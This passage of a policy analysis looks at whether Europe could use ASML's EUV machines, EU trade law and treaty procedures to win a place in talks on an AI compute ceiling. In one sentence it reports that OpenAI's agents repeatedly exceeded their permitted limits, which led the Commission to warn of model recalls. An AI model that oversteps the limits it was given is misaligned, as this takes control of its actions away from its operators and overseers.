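A chip has many patterned layers. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material. Shorter wavelengths of light can print finer lines. ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre) or more. The best of them, called immersion machines, put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

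That light is difficult to produce. Inside the machine, about 50,000 tiny droplets of molten tin fall every second. A laser from the German company Trumpf hits each droplet twice, first to flatten it and then to turn it into a plasma, a hot gas of charged particles that gives off EUV light. Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Zeiss, another German company, makes the mirrors. Each reflects only about 70% of the light, so after ten reflections very little remains:

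0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3%

The light source therefore has to be extremely powerful, and for years it was too weak for mass production. In 2013 ASML bought its American supplier, Cymer of San Diego, to speed up development. Cymer still makes important parts of the source, which is one reason the United States can claim a say over the finished machine.

The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon sell DUV machines, but neither has brought an EUV machine to market. ASML had help that a newcomer would struggle to get. It joined an American research programme on EUV in the 1990s, and in 2012 its customers Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to fund part of its development. Even so, 13 years passed between its first test machines in 2006 and large-scale chip production with EUV in 2019. ASML also owns almost a quarter of the Zeiss division that makes the mirrors, so a rival would probably have to find another supplier.

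### Sales and customers

In the third quarter of 2026, ASML sold 17 EUV machines for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). At that rate it would sell nearly 70 a year, compared with 44 in 2024. It also sold 104 older machines that quarter. Taiwan bought 32% of ASML's equipment by value, South Korea 31%, China 23% and the United States 13%, which leaves about 1% for Europe and the rest of the world. The main buyers of EUV machines are TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, and Intel and Micron in the United States.

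ASML had planned to raise its machine-making capacity by 30% in 2027 and perhaps by another 30% in 2028 (Gore-Langton, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, 2026), but it now expects to fall short of demand in both years. Some customers are already interested in orders for 2030. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, attributed the rising forecasts mainly to expected spending on AI (International Business Times, *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030*, 2026). The company therefore has a strong commercial reason to oppose a limit on AI, even apart from its stake in Mistral.

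### Export controls from 2019 to 2024

In 2018 a Chinese chipmaker, SMIC, ordered an EUV machine from ASML. American officials reportedly checked whether they could block the sale themselves under a rule covering foreign goods with more than 25% American content by value, but the machine fell below that level. They therefore needed the Dutch government to stop the sale, and lobbied it to do so. The Dutch government let ASML's export licence lapse in 2019, and ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

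The United States next turned to immersion DUV machines. The Dutch plan to require export licences for them became public in March 2023, when the Netherlands lacked broad EU support, according to the headline of Olsthoorn's analysis, *Nederland mist brede rug EU in kwestie ASML*. From September 2023, the Netherlands required a licence to export the NXT:2000i and more advanced models.

In October 2023 the United States went further and restricted shipments to China of two older models, the 1970i and 1980i, because they contained some American parts. This time those parts did not have to make up a quarter of a machine's value. Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for the country's sovereignty, and ASML had to deal with both Dutch and American licensing systems.

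In September 2024 the Dutch government took over export licensing for both machine models. NOS's *Strengere regels voor ASML voor export chipmachines naar China* quotes the trade minister, Reinette Klever, as saying she made the decision "for our security". But tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, which relays Reuters, reports that the new Dutch rules copied the American wording on lithography. The government had regained the right to issue the licences by adopting much the same rule. ASML got simpler paperwork, and there is no sign that the Netherlands asked for anything related to AI, such as access to American AI models.

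### The MATCH Act

In spring 2026, members of both parties in Congress proposed the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act (US House of Representatives, *MATCH Act*, 2026), which would leave the Dutch even less choice. It would extend the ban to every immersion DUV machine and further restrict servicing in China, according to van Gerven (2026), in *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk. The sponsors had a commercial motive as well as a military one. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) complained that American controls were stricter than those of allies, which put American companies last.

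ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains how Congress could impose American chip controls on ASML, a Dutch company. Allies would have 150 days to match the American controls. After that, the United States would apply its Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which it claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. If ASML disobeyed, Washington could fine it, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology. The last would be the worst, because ASML could not easily replace Cymer's parts.

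Dutch ministers went to Washington twice in a short period to argue against the bill, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). The bill seemed unlikely to pass until November, when new evidence emerged that smugglers had moved Nvidia chips to China. Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, argued that the scandal weakened Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had been the most influential opponent of tougher controls.

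By early December the leaders of both houses and the relevant committee chairman had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported a concession that would let ASML service restricted machines in China with American permission. Earlier drafts would have banned the work outright. The administration would also have some discretion over enforcement.

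The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands would not let others dictate its laws. According to Metro's *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026), he also complained that the United States was sending very advanced AI chips to China while asking its allies to sell less. He objected mainly to the Match Act's reach beyond American borders, and pointed out that Dutch controls were already very strict. The Netherlands may therefore still accept a limit it has negotiated.

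### China's own machines

A European threat to withhold machines would lose force if China learned to make its own. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. China may be faster than ASML was, because it knows that the design works. But it still has to make mirrors as good as those from Zeiss and machines reliable enough to run all day in a factory.

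Chinese chipmakers use immersion DUV machines and print each fine layer in several passes. Fouquet said in 2024 that they could make 5-nanometre chips this way, and possibly 3-nanometre ones, but that the share of working chips would fall until production no longer made economic sense. A government that cares more about having AI chips than about profit may make them anyway. Chinese lithography companies are also gradually improving their own machines, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*.

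### How long a delivery stop would take to work

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 the Dutch government stopped all EUV deliveries outside the EU in order to win a place in American and Chinese talks on AI. The machines already in factories would keep printing chips, so the first effect would be on growth. From past sales, customers probably have about 380 EUV machines. If ASML would otherwise have delivered 88 in 2027, which is 30% more than its recent annual rate, then after a year the world's EUV capacity would be smaller than it would have been by:

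88 ÷ (380 + 88) ≈ 19%

Data centres would notice later still, because a new machine does not produce usable computing power at once.

| Stage | Assumed time |
|---|---|
| Install and test the machine | 6 months |
| Process the wafers | 4 months |
| Package the chips and build servers | 2 months |
| Install the servers in a data centre | 2 months |
| Total | 14 months |

A machine that failed to arrive in January 2027 would therefore first be missed in about March 2028. AI companies could put off the shortage further by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops for existing capacity. Assume that AI uses 30% of EUV capacity at the start, needs half as much again each year, and could take at most half of the total. It reaches that limit after *t* years, where:

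0.3 × 1.5ᵗ = 0.5, so *t* ≈ 1.26 years, or 15 months

If the stages after installation take eight months, the shortage would begin to affect AI computing about 23 months after the stop, near the end of 2028. Data centres would still receive new chips, but the number arriving each month would stop rising. Better chip designs would also get more computing out of each wafer. These assumptions are rough, and a different limit on AI's share could move the date by a year or more, but Europe would not get a quick result under any plausible assumptions.

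Stopping service and spare parts would work faster. Tin gradually dirties the mirror nearest the plasma, and ASML's engineers work inside customers' factories to keep the machines running. Without servicing, the share of working chips from Chinese DUV factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). EUV machines are more delicate. If their output began to fall after three to six months, data centres would receive fewer chips after 11 to 14 months. Stopping service would reduce existing production as well as growth, so it would do far more economic damage. ASML can reportedly also disable its machines in Taiwan remotely, as a precaution against a Chinese invasion, but a Dutch government seems very unlikely to do that to a friendly country to gain a seat at a conference.

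### Whom a stop would hurt

Taiwan and South Korea would suffer first, although neither decides who takes part in talks on AI. American AI companies would suffer later through their suppliers, since TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips. China would lose almost nothing because it already cannot buy EUV machines, and it would gain time to catch up. Washington would then have a strong argument against the Dutch, even among Europeans who wanted a limit on AI.

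To put equal pressure on China, the Netherlands would also have to stop supplying and servicing its immersion DUV machines, which is roughly what the MATCH Act demands. The effect would be slow, because Chinese companies have stockpiled enough machines for about three years of expansion, according to IO+. Reiners warned that China might punish the Netherlands for cutting off service. Chinese controls on rare earths had already hurt European companies in 2025. After talking to Chinese ministers, Sjoerdsma did not expect China to retaliate against the Netherlands over the American law. He might be less confident if the decision were his own.

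Europe would also hurt itself. EUV machines brought in about 35% of ASML's revenue in the third quarter, and Zeiss and Trumpf would lose orders too. Intel's plant in Ireland can make chips with EUV. But Europe imports nearly all its AI chips, including those that Mistral and the gigafactories need, so a stop could restrain European AI along with everyone else's. Carmakers would be less affected at first, because most of their chips come from older machines.

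### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that took effect in December 2023, applies when a non-EU country restricts or threatens to restrict trade or investment to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular measure.

The Commission first examines the case, normally for up to four months. If it finds coercion, it asks the Council to confirm the finding, which the Council should do within about ten weeks, according to Mondaq's *The EU Anti-Coercion Regulation*. Confirmation takes a qualified majority of at least 55% of member states (15 of the 27) with at least 65% of the EU's population, so no single government can block it. The EU then asks the other country to stop. If that fails, it can impose countermeasures such as tariffs, limits on public procurement or export licences, as Quartz's *The EU is wielding a new weapon in its trade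 battle* explained in 2023.

Export licences are the main issue for ASML. In theory, they could let Europe as a whole, and not only the Netherlands, use the company's machines as leverage, even if the Dutch government objected. But other governments would be very unlikely to risk Europe's most valuable company against the wishes of its home country.

The MATCH Act seems to fit the definition well, since it threatens ASML's trade unless the Netherlands changes its export rules. The Commission would still have to consider whether the American concerns were legitimate. Four months and ten weeks add up to more than six months, while the American bill gave allies about five, but the Commission could start earlier because a threat is enough.

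No official has publicly proposed using the Anti-Coercion Instrument for ASML in the reported debate. The French trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, came closest when he said "all European Union instruments remain available", according to Bloomberg's *France Joins the Dutch in Opposing Proposed US Export Curbs*. But he added that France would not react impulsively. After EU trade ministers met on 30 November, he said the EU would "have a response" if the law affected European companies. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, preferred to keep talking. "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," he said, according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*. He and Sjoerdsma declined to describe any countermeasures, according to Omroep Brabant's *EU steunt Nederland in strijd tegen Amerikaanse 'Anti-ASML-wet'*. The Dutch had wide support, which they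 had lacked in 2023.

In May 2026, seeking a faster option, Macron called for a European equivalent of Section 301, the law that lets the US Trade Representative investigate a foreign practice and respond without waiting for anyone else. European Law Blog's *A ‘Section 301 à l’Européenne’ for Semiconductors* concludes that the Anti-Coercion Instrument cannot serve that purpose for semiconductors.

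The instrument would be even less useful for winning a place in AI talks. The United States would probably not be coercing Europe in the legal sense if it left Europe out, or if it cut off access to its models without demanding anything from European governments, as it did in June 2026. The instrument would apply if Washington threatened to withhold chips until the EU accepted a compute ceiling.

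### Whether ASML earns Europe a seat

The best argument that ASML gives Europe leverage is that no one can expand production of the most advanced chips without it. An agreement to slow the growth of computing power would be much easier to enforce if the Netherlands controlled new deliveries of ASML's machines. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, however, those sales would need American and Chinese consent, so Europe would give up this leverage when it joined.

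ASML could also help to track chips. A few hundred EUV machines are easier to watch than millions of chips, and they record how many wafers they expose. Inspectors could then keep accounts much as Euratom does for nuclear material:

unaccounted chips = wafers processed × working chips per wafer − chips declared

A factory that processes 10,000 wafers with about 40 working AI chips on each should declare about 400,000 chips. If inspectors know the share of working chips only to within 5%, as many as 20,000 could go missing without the accounts showing it. That is 1,250 times the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s for undeclared sites, so inspectors could use ASML's records to check other evidence but could not enforce such a low limit with them alone. They would also need information from the chipmaker, since a wafer count does not show whether a factory made phone chips or AI chips.

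The United States may build a tracking system without European help. The same defence package includes the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Nvidia has already said it will require many foreign customers to use software that can do this. A European role would be more valuable if China refused to trust American tracking.

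Despite these advantages, Europe does not control ASML as a single actor. The Dutch government issues the licences, so France cannot offer them in a negotiation. The United States could also respond to a halt in deliveries by withholding Cymer's parts, which would prolong the halt but also make ASML's recovery depend on Washington. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) expects that even a cautious joint AI programme by middle powers could provoke American restrictions on chips and cloud services, or pressure through security relationships. It advises against using lithography as leverage at all. The Dutch government relies on American forces to deter Russia, so it would have good reason to take that advice.

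Peter Wennink, who ran ASML until 2024, said Europe need not use the company against anyone but could have told others to leave it alone, because each side needs the other's technology. That warning might deter Washington from treating Europe badly, but it is a poor way to force a negotiation. Mutual dependence did not stop Congress from advancing the MATCH Act.

The Netherlands might gain more by cooperating than by making a threat. American officials would have to negotiate with allies before imposing the new controls, and they would benefit from Dutch enforcement. During those negotiations, the Dutch government could offer to tighten its rules in return for dependable access to American models or a part in the talks with China. The trade would be awkward because, as Reiners pointed out, European governments do not share the American interest in weakening Chinese AI. They also benefit from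 Chinese competition with American laboratories. The offer would lose much of its value once the United States could impose the controls without Dutch consent. Neither Sjoerdsma nor Šefčovič is reported to have proposed such a trade.

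## Who would negotiate for Europe

The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, France controls its own military computers, and the EU regulates the AI models that companies sell in Europe. No single body could commit Europe to a compute ceiling that covered all three. The EU could sign an agreement on civil AI, but each state would have to sign for its own armed forces. Governments have also bypassed the formal procedure with faster arrangements that are not binding.

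### How the EU makes a treaty

Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets out the procedure. For a treaty on civil AI, it would work like this:

1. The Commission asks the Council for a mandate, and the Council can attach instructions.
2. The Commission negotiates, usually consulting a committee of national officials.
3. The Council authorises the EU's signature, which does not yet bind it.
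4. The European Parliament gives or refuses its consent. It cannot amend the text.
5. The Council concludes the agreement, which then binds the EU institutions and all 27 member states.

Parliament must consent to a treaty if it shares the power to make laws on the same subject inside the EU. Marco Perugini explains in Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) that the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, wants Parliament's power over treaties to mirror its power over legislation. Parliament adopted the AI Act jointly with the Council, so it would have a vote on a treaty on the same subject.

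The Council normally decides by qualified majority, so France could not stop a treaty on frontier AI by itself. Blocking a decision on population grounds takes at least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's people. France, Germany and Italy, which resisted binding duties for AI developers in 2023, have about 47% of the population between them but would still need a fourth government. Any member state can also ask the Court of Justice whether a planned agreement is compatible with EU law. In 2014 the Court found that the EU's planned accession to the European Convention on Human Rights was incompatible, which halted it.

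### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The EU has already completed this procedure once for AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, drafted a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Commission received its mandate in November 2022 and signed for the EU in September 2024. Parliament consented in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), about three and a half years after the Commission received its mandate.

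No member state joined the convention in its own name. The Council of the EU reasoned in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) that the convention largely overlaps with the AI Act and could affect common EU rules, which gives the EU the exclusive right to conclude it. Member states still kept close control, because each government may send a representative with the Commission's delegation and the Council must help to prepare every position the Commission takes.

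The convention and the AI Act both exclude activities that protect national security. The ministers also told the Commission not to discuss or take any position on such activities when the convention's parties meet. They cited Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. A Commission team with similar instructions could not discuss military computers in negotiations on a compute ceiling.

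The EU also wants 27 votes in the convention's governing conference, one for each member state. If it cannot get them, the Commission is supposed to propose that member states join as well. A treaty that gave the EU one seat and one vote would probably meet the same objection, particularly from France, which is used to having its own seat.

The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. In a June 2026 copy of the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page in Verdragenbank, a Dutch government database, the EU's entry lists no date for the convention taking effect. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, and its 27 governments are staying out of the convention, so the three ratifications must come from the Council's other 19 members, such as Britain, Norway or Moldova.

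The convention sets out general principles that EU law already satisfies, and the ministers wrote that they would assess case by case who should sign any later AI agreement. The convention therefore does not prove that the EU can sign every AI treaty alone.

### Mixed agreements and foreign policy

A treaty that also covered powers the member states have kept would normally be a mixed agreement, which each state must ratify under its own constitution. In October 2016 the parliament of Wallonia, a Belgian region of 3.6 million people, held up the EU's trade agreement with Canada for about two weeks. Most of that agreement has applied provisionally since 2017, despite the French Senate's vote against ratifying it in 2024. The EU could also apply its own part of an AI treaty early, but the provisional rules would not cover any country's military computers.

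Mixed agreements can be quick when governments want them to be. States adopted the Paris climate agreement in December 2015. The EU and seven of its members, including France and Germany, ratified it less than ten months later, without waiting for the other members.

Foreign and security policy agreements follow different rules. The Council must approve them unanimously, the EU's foreign policy chief usually negotiates them instead of the Commission, and Parliament's consent is not required if they concern foreign policy alone. The Court of Justice looks at an agreement's main purpose to decide which rules apply. A compute ceiling presented as product safety could pass by qualified majority, but every government would have a veto if it were presented as arms control. Comparing frontier AI with nuclear weapons to win support for a treaty might therefore make it harder for the EU to join one.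 Arms control has mostly been left to the member states. All 27 belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the EU itself belongs to neither.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act is the only binding instrument on frontier AI that covers the whole EU. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is not dangerous enough to qualify. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it can change the threshold without a new law.

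Developers above the threshold must report serious incidents, test their models by trying to make them misbehave, and protect them from theft. They must consider dangers including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber attacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Releasing a model's weights openly does not exempt a developer from these duties. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

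The Act does not limit how capable a model may be. A company that trains with 10²⁷ FLOP has the same duties as one that barely passes 10²⁵. The Act also applies mainly to models that companies put on the EU market, wherever they trained them. It covers a model trained in Texas and sold in Lyon, but probably not one that a laboratory in Lyon trains for its own research and never releases. A restraint agreement would have to cover both, because people who fear losing control of AI also worry about what happens inside laboratories.

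The closest the EU comes to restraining development is in a voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, a company decides in advance how much of each risk it would accept, and promises not to continue developing or releasing a model that exceeds that level. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral have signed. The code places the promise that companies made in Seoul under a regulator's oversight, but each company still sets its own limit.

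### The Commission's powers since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk and impose fines. It can also restrict access to a model in the EU (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The Commission's AI Office first used its powers later that month, when it sent formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Some requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and asked about security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that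 had not published a summary of their training data. According to Mondaq, such requests are a preliminary step, and the AI Office can follow them with its own evaluation if the answers are inadequate.

On 11 September, after OpenAI's agents had repeatedly exceeded their permitted limits, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. The Commission is also building secure environments to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission is not known to have fined anyone or removed a model under these powers.

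A recall would take a model off the European market, but it would not require the developer to delete the model or stop training a bigger one, and it could not retrieve copies of an open-weight model. The Commission does not seem to want more. When journalists asked Regnier in September whether it favoured speeding up or slowing down frontier AI, he replied that it favoured innovation that complied with the AI Act. Companies had to prove that their services were safe, according to Politis' *Καινοτομία στην AI μόνο με αυστηρή συμμόρφωση στην Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση*.

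The EU could still turn the Act's threshold into a ceiling. It based the Act largely on its power to harmonise rules for the internal market, and that power can support a ban. In 2004 the Court of Justice upheld the EU's ban on selling snus, a moist oral tobacco. A ban on selling models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would rest on similar reasoning. A ban on training them would be easier to challenge, because a company can train a model without selling it.

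### Dividing up a compute ceiling

The table breaks an agreement on a compute ceiling into parts and shows who would probably decide each one. The law on training and inspection is uncertain because the Court of Justice has never ruled on either.

| Part of the agreement | Who decides | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on selling models above the ceiling | The EU | Four governments with over 35% of the population, or Parliament |
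| Ban on civil training above the ceiling | Probably the EU | The same, or any government if the treaty is mixed |
| Foreign inspectors in civil data centres | The EU and the host state | The host state, in practice |
| Export limits on chips and chip-making machines | The EU sets common rules and states issue licences | The licensing state, in practice |
| Limits on military computers | Each state | Each state, for its own computers |
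| Sanctions against countries outside the agreement | The EU, as foreign policy | Any one government |

If the EU alone joined, the agreement could cover Mistral and the gigafactories but not Asgard or the computers that simulate French nuclear weapons. France would have to agree separately to any limits on those sites.

Every member state, including France, Hungary and Malta, would have a veto over a mixed agreement. A government with no AI laboratory could use that veto to win something unrelated, such as EU money. This is a good reason to keep the military part short, or to put it in a separate treaty among the few European states with large military computers. The EU could then join the civil part by majority vote.

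France has less freedom to act alone than its nuclear history might suggest. The Court of Justice ruled in 1971 that member states may not make international agreements that affect common EU rules, and the AI Act now provides such rules for general-purpose models. France could probably still promise to limit its military and publicly owned computers. It could also argue that the Act governs the sale of models and leaves their training to member states, but the Commission might well sue.

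### Pax Silica and the French objections

Governments can avoid most of these difficulties by agreeing to something non-binding. The EU did so with Pax Silica, the supply-chain initiative that the United States launched in December 2025.

On 27 March 2026 the Commission asked the member states' ambassadors for permission to negotiate the EU's entry into Pax Silica, but did not get it. Paulic, in *Semiconductors*, reported that France would have voted against the request. France feared that the initiative would mainly serve American economic interests, that the United States would dominate its governance and that Europe would become too dependent on American technology. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reports that France saw the initiative as an attempt to colonise Europe, but names no official who said so.

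France denied that it had acted alone. Agence Europe's *'Pax Silica' and semi-conductors* (2026) quotes French diplomats as saying that seven other countries had also asked for clarification and objected to Washington's refusal to negotiate. If so, the eight countries may have had enough votes to block the mandate. If France was alone, the other governments could have overruled it by an ordinary qualified majority but chose to wait.

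The main change over the next two months was in what the Commission promised the member states. According to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*, the Commission agreed to seek the Council's guidance before Pax Silica meetings and to preserve European unity, because some governments feared that Washington would try to divide them. It also confirmed that the declaration was not legally binding and did not affect the EU's freedom to regulate or national powers over export controls. Washington gave assurances that the initiative would not replace the G7's work. France seems to have gained more control over the Commission than over the United States.

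The ambassadors approved entry into Pax Silica in early June. Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, signed the declaration at the State Department on 23 June, according to XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*. Germany and the Netherlands signed the same day in their own names, and Finland and Sweden had already joined separately.

The Commission joined on the understanding that an August 2025 joint statement with the United States guaranteed Europe's access to advanced chips. It planned to ask Washington to confirm this, but agreed to join before it had an answer. Promising restraint on a similarly unconfirmed understanding would be a bad deal.

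The signature came less than three months after the failed vote. Perugini objects that the European Parliament never debated the decision. Parliament had no vote because a non-binding text falls outside Article 218, but Pax Silica has a proposed $250 million fund and a joint training programme that could make leaving difficult. A non-binding text would be less useful for a compute ceiling. The Commission could sign a declaration that Europe would respect a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but the EU would need legislation to hold Mistral to it, and Parliament would vote on that legislation.

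### The Paris Call without the EU

The EU is also often absent when its members act on their own. The leaders of eight other countries and officials from the UN took part in the meeting that produced the Paris Call. The official list of participants included nobody from the EU, and dpa-AFX asked in *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* whether Macron was bypassing the EU.

Neither the French presidency nor the Commission appears to have given a reason. The EU did not object in principle to non-binding texts on frontier AI, since von der Leyen had signed the Call for Control seven weeks earlier. Macron had included her in June, when she spoke at his G7 lunch on AI, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026).

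There are two possible explanations, both of them guesses. France had spent the autumn trying to create a G7 group to test advanced models and share information on incidents. UA.News' *US did not support France’s initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026) reported that Anne Le Hénanff, the French digital minister, told the Senate the United States would not join a statement with the other six countries. Macron may then have gathered whoever was willing at short notice. The Commission may also have been wary of signing voluntary promises alongside companies it regulates.

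Four days later, all 27 leaders met in Dublin for their first summit on AI. António Costa, who chairs their meetings, named the G7, the G20 and the UN as places where the EU could help shape international standards, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026). Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026) reported that Estonia and Finland wanted a common EU system for responding to serious AI incidents. Nobody is reported to have asked for a mandate to negotiate limits.

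### Three states and the EU: the Iran format

In October 2003 the French, German and British foreign ministers flew to Tehran without an EU mandate and persuaded Iran to suspend uranium enrichment. Italy and other member states resented being left out, and the following year Javier Solana, then the EU's foreign policy chief, joined the talks on behalf of the rest. The United States, China and Russia joined in 2006. Solana's successors coordinated the group until it reached a deal with Iran in July 2015.

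Having only three negotiators, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, let Europe start nuclear talks with Iran quickly and keep secrets. All three states had nuclear expertise, and France and the United Kingdom had permanent seats on the UN Security Council. The EU added access to the European market, which the three could not offer on their own. All member states had to approve the EU's oil embargo on Iran in 2012 and its removal after the deal, so governments that were not negotiating kept a veto over the main thing Europe had to offer.

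The 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which Europe helped to negotiate, was a political commitment rather than a treaty, and President Trump abandoned it in 2018. The EU made it illegal for European companies to obey the renewed American sanctions, yet the French oil company Total left Iran because it could not risk losing access to American banks. European AI companies depend on American chips at least as heavily as Total depended on those banks. If Washington left an AI agreement that Europe had helped to arrange, Europe would have little power to keep it working.

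European governments still use this kind of team. EU leaders agreed in Dublin that the EU institutions and five countries, the "E5", would represent Europe in peace negotiations over Ukraine, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. For AI, a sensible team would include the Commission for the AI Act, France for Mistral and its military computers, the Netherlands for ASML, Germany for its economic weight, and Britain for DeepMind and its experienced AI Security Institute. Britain, which has left the EU, would have to implement the result under its own law.

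### Comparing the formats

| Format | Speed | Coverage | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU as a party | Three and a half years for the AI convention | Civil AI in 27 countries, no military computers | High for civil AI, because the Commission can investigate and fine |
| Mixed agreement | Under a year for the EU to join the Paris climate agreement, much longer for the Canadian trade deal | Civil and military AI | Highest once every state has ratified |
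| France with a few states and the EU | Months for a first understanding, 12 years for the full Iran deal | Whatever those states control, until the EU legislates | Moderate, because governments outside the team vote later |
| France alone | Weeks for a declaration, longer for a treaty | French military and public computers, and perhaps training in France | Low for civil AI, because Mistral could train in another EU country |

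Speed matters more for AI than it did for trade or climate. If algorithms improve threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then over the three and a half years that the EU took to join the AI convention, a fixed ceiling would become looser by a factor of:

3³·⁵ ≈ 47

Negotiators could correct for this by letting a technical body lower the figure, much as the Commission can already adjust the threshold in the AI Act. But that would give the body power over Mistral, and France's conduct over Pax Silica suggests that it would insist on the Council supervising the body.

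No format is best on all three counts, but governments could use them in sequence. A small team could negotiate the main terms with the Commission present. The EU could then apply the civil part provisionally by majority vote while national parliaments considered the military part. The Council would have to give the Commission its mandate at the start, so that governments outside the team agreed to the team's aims before it made any promises. EU leaders are due to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027, ten weeks before France begins choosing a new president.
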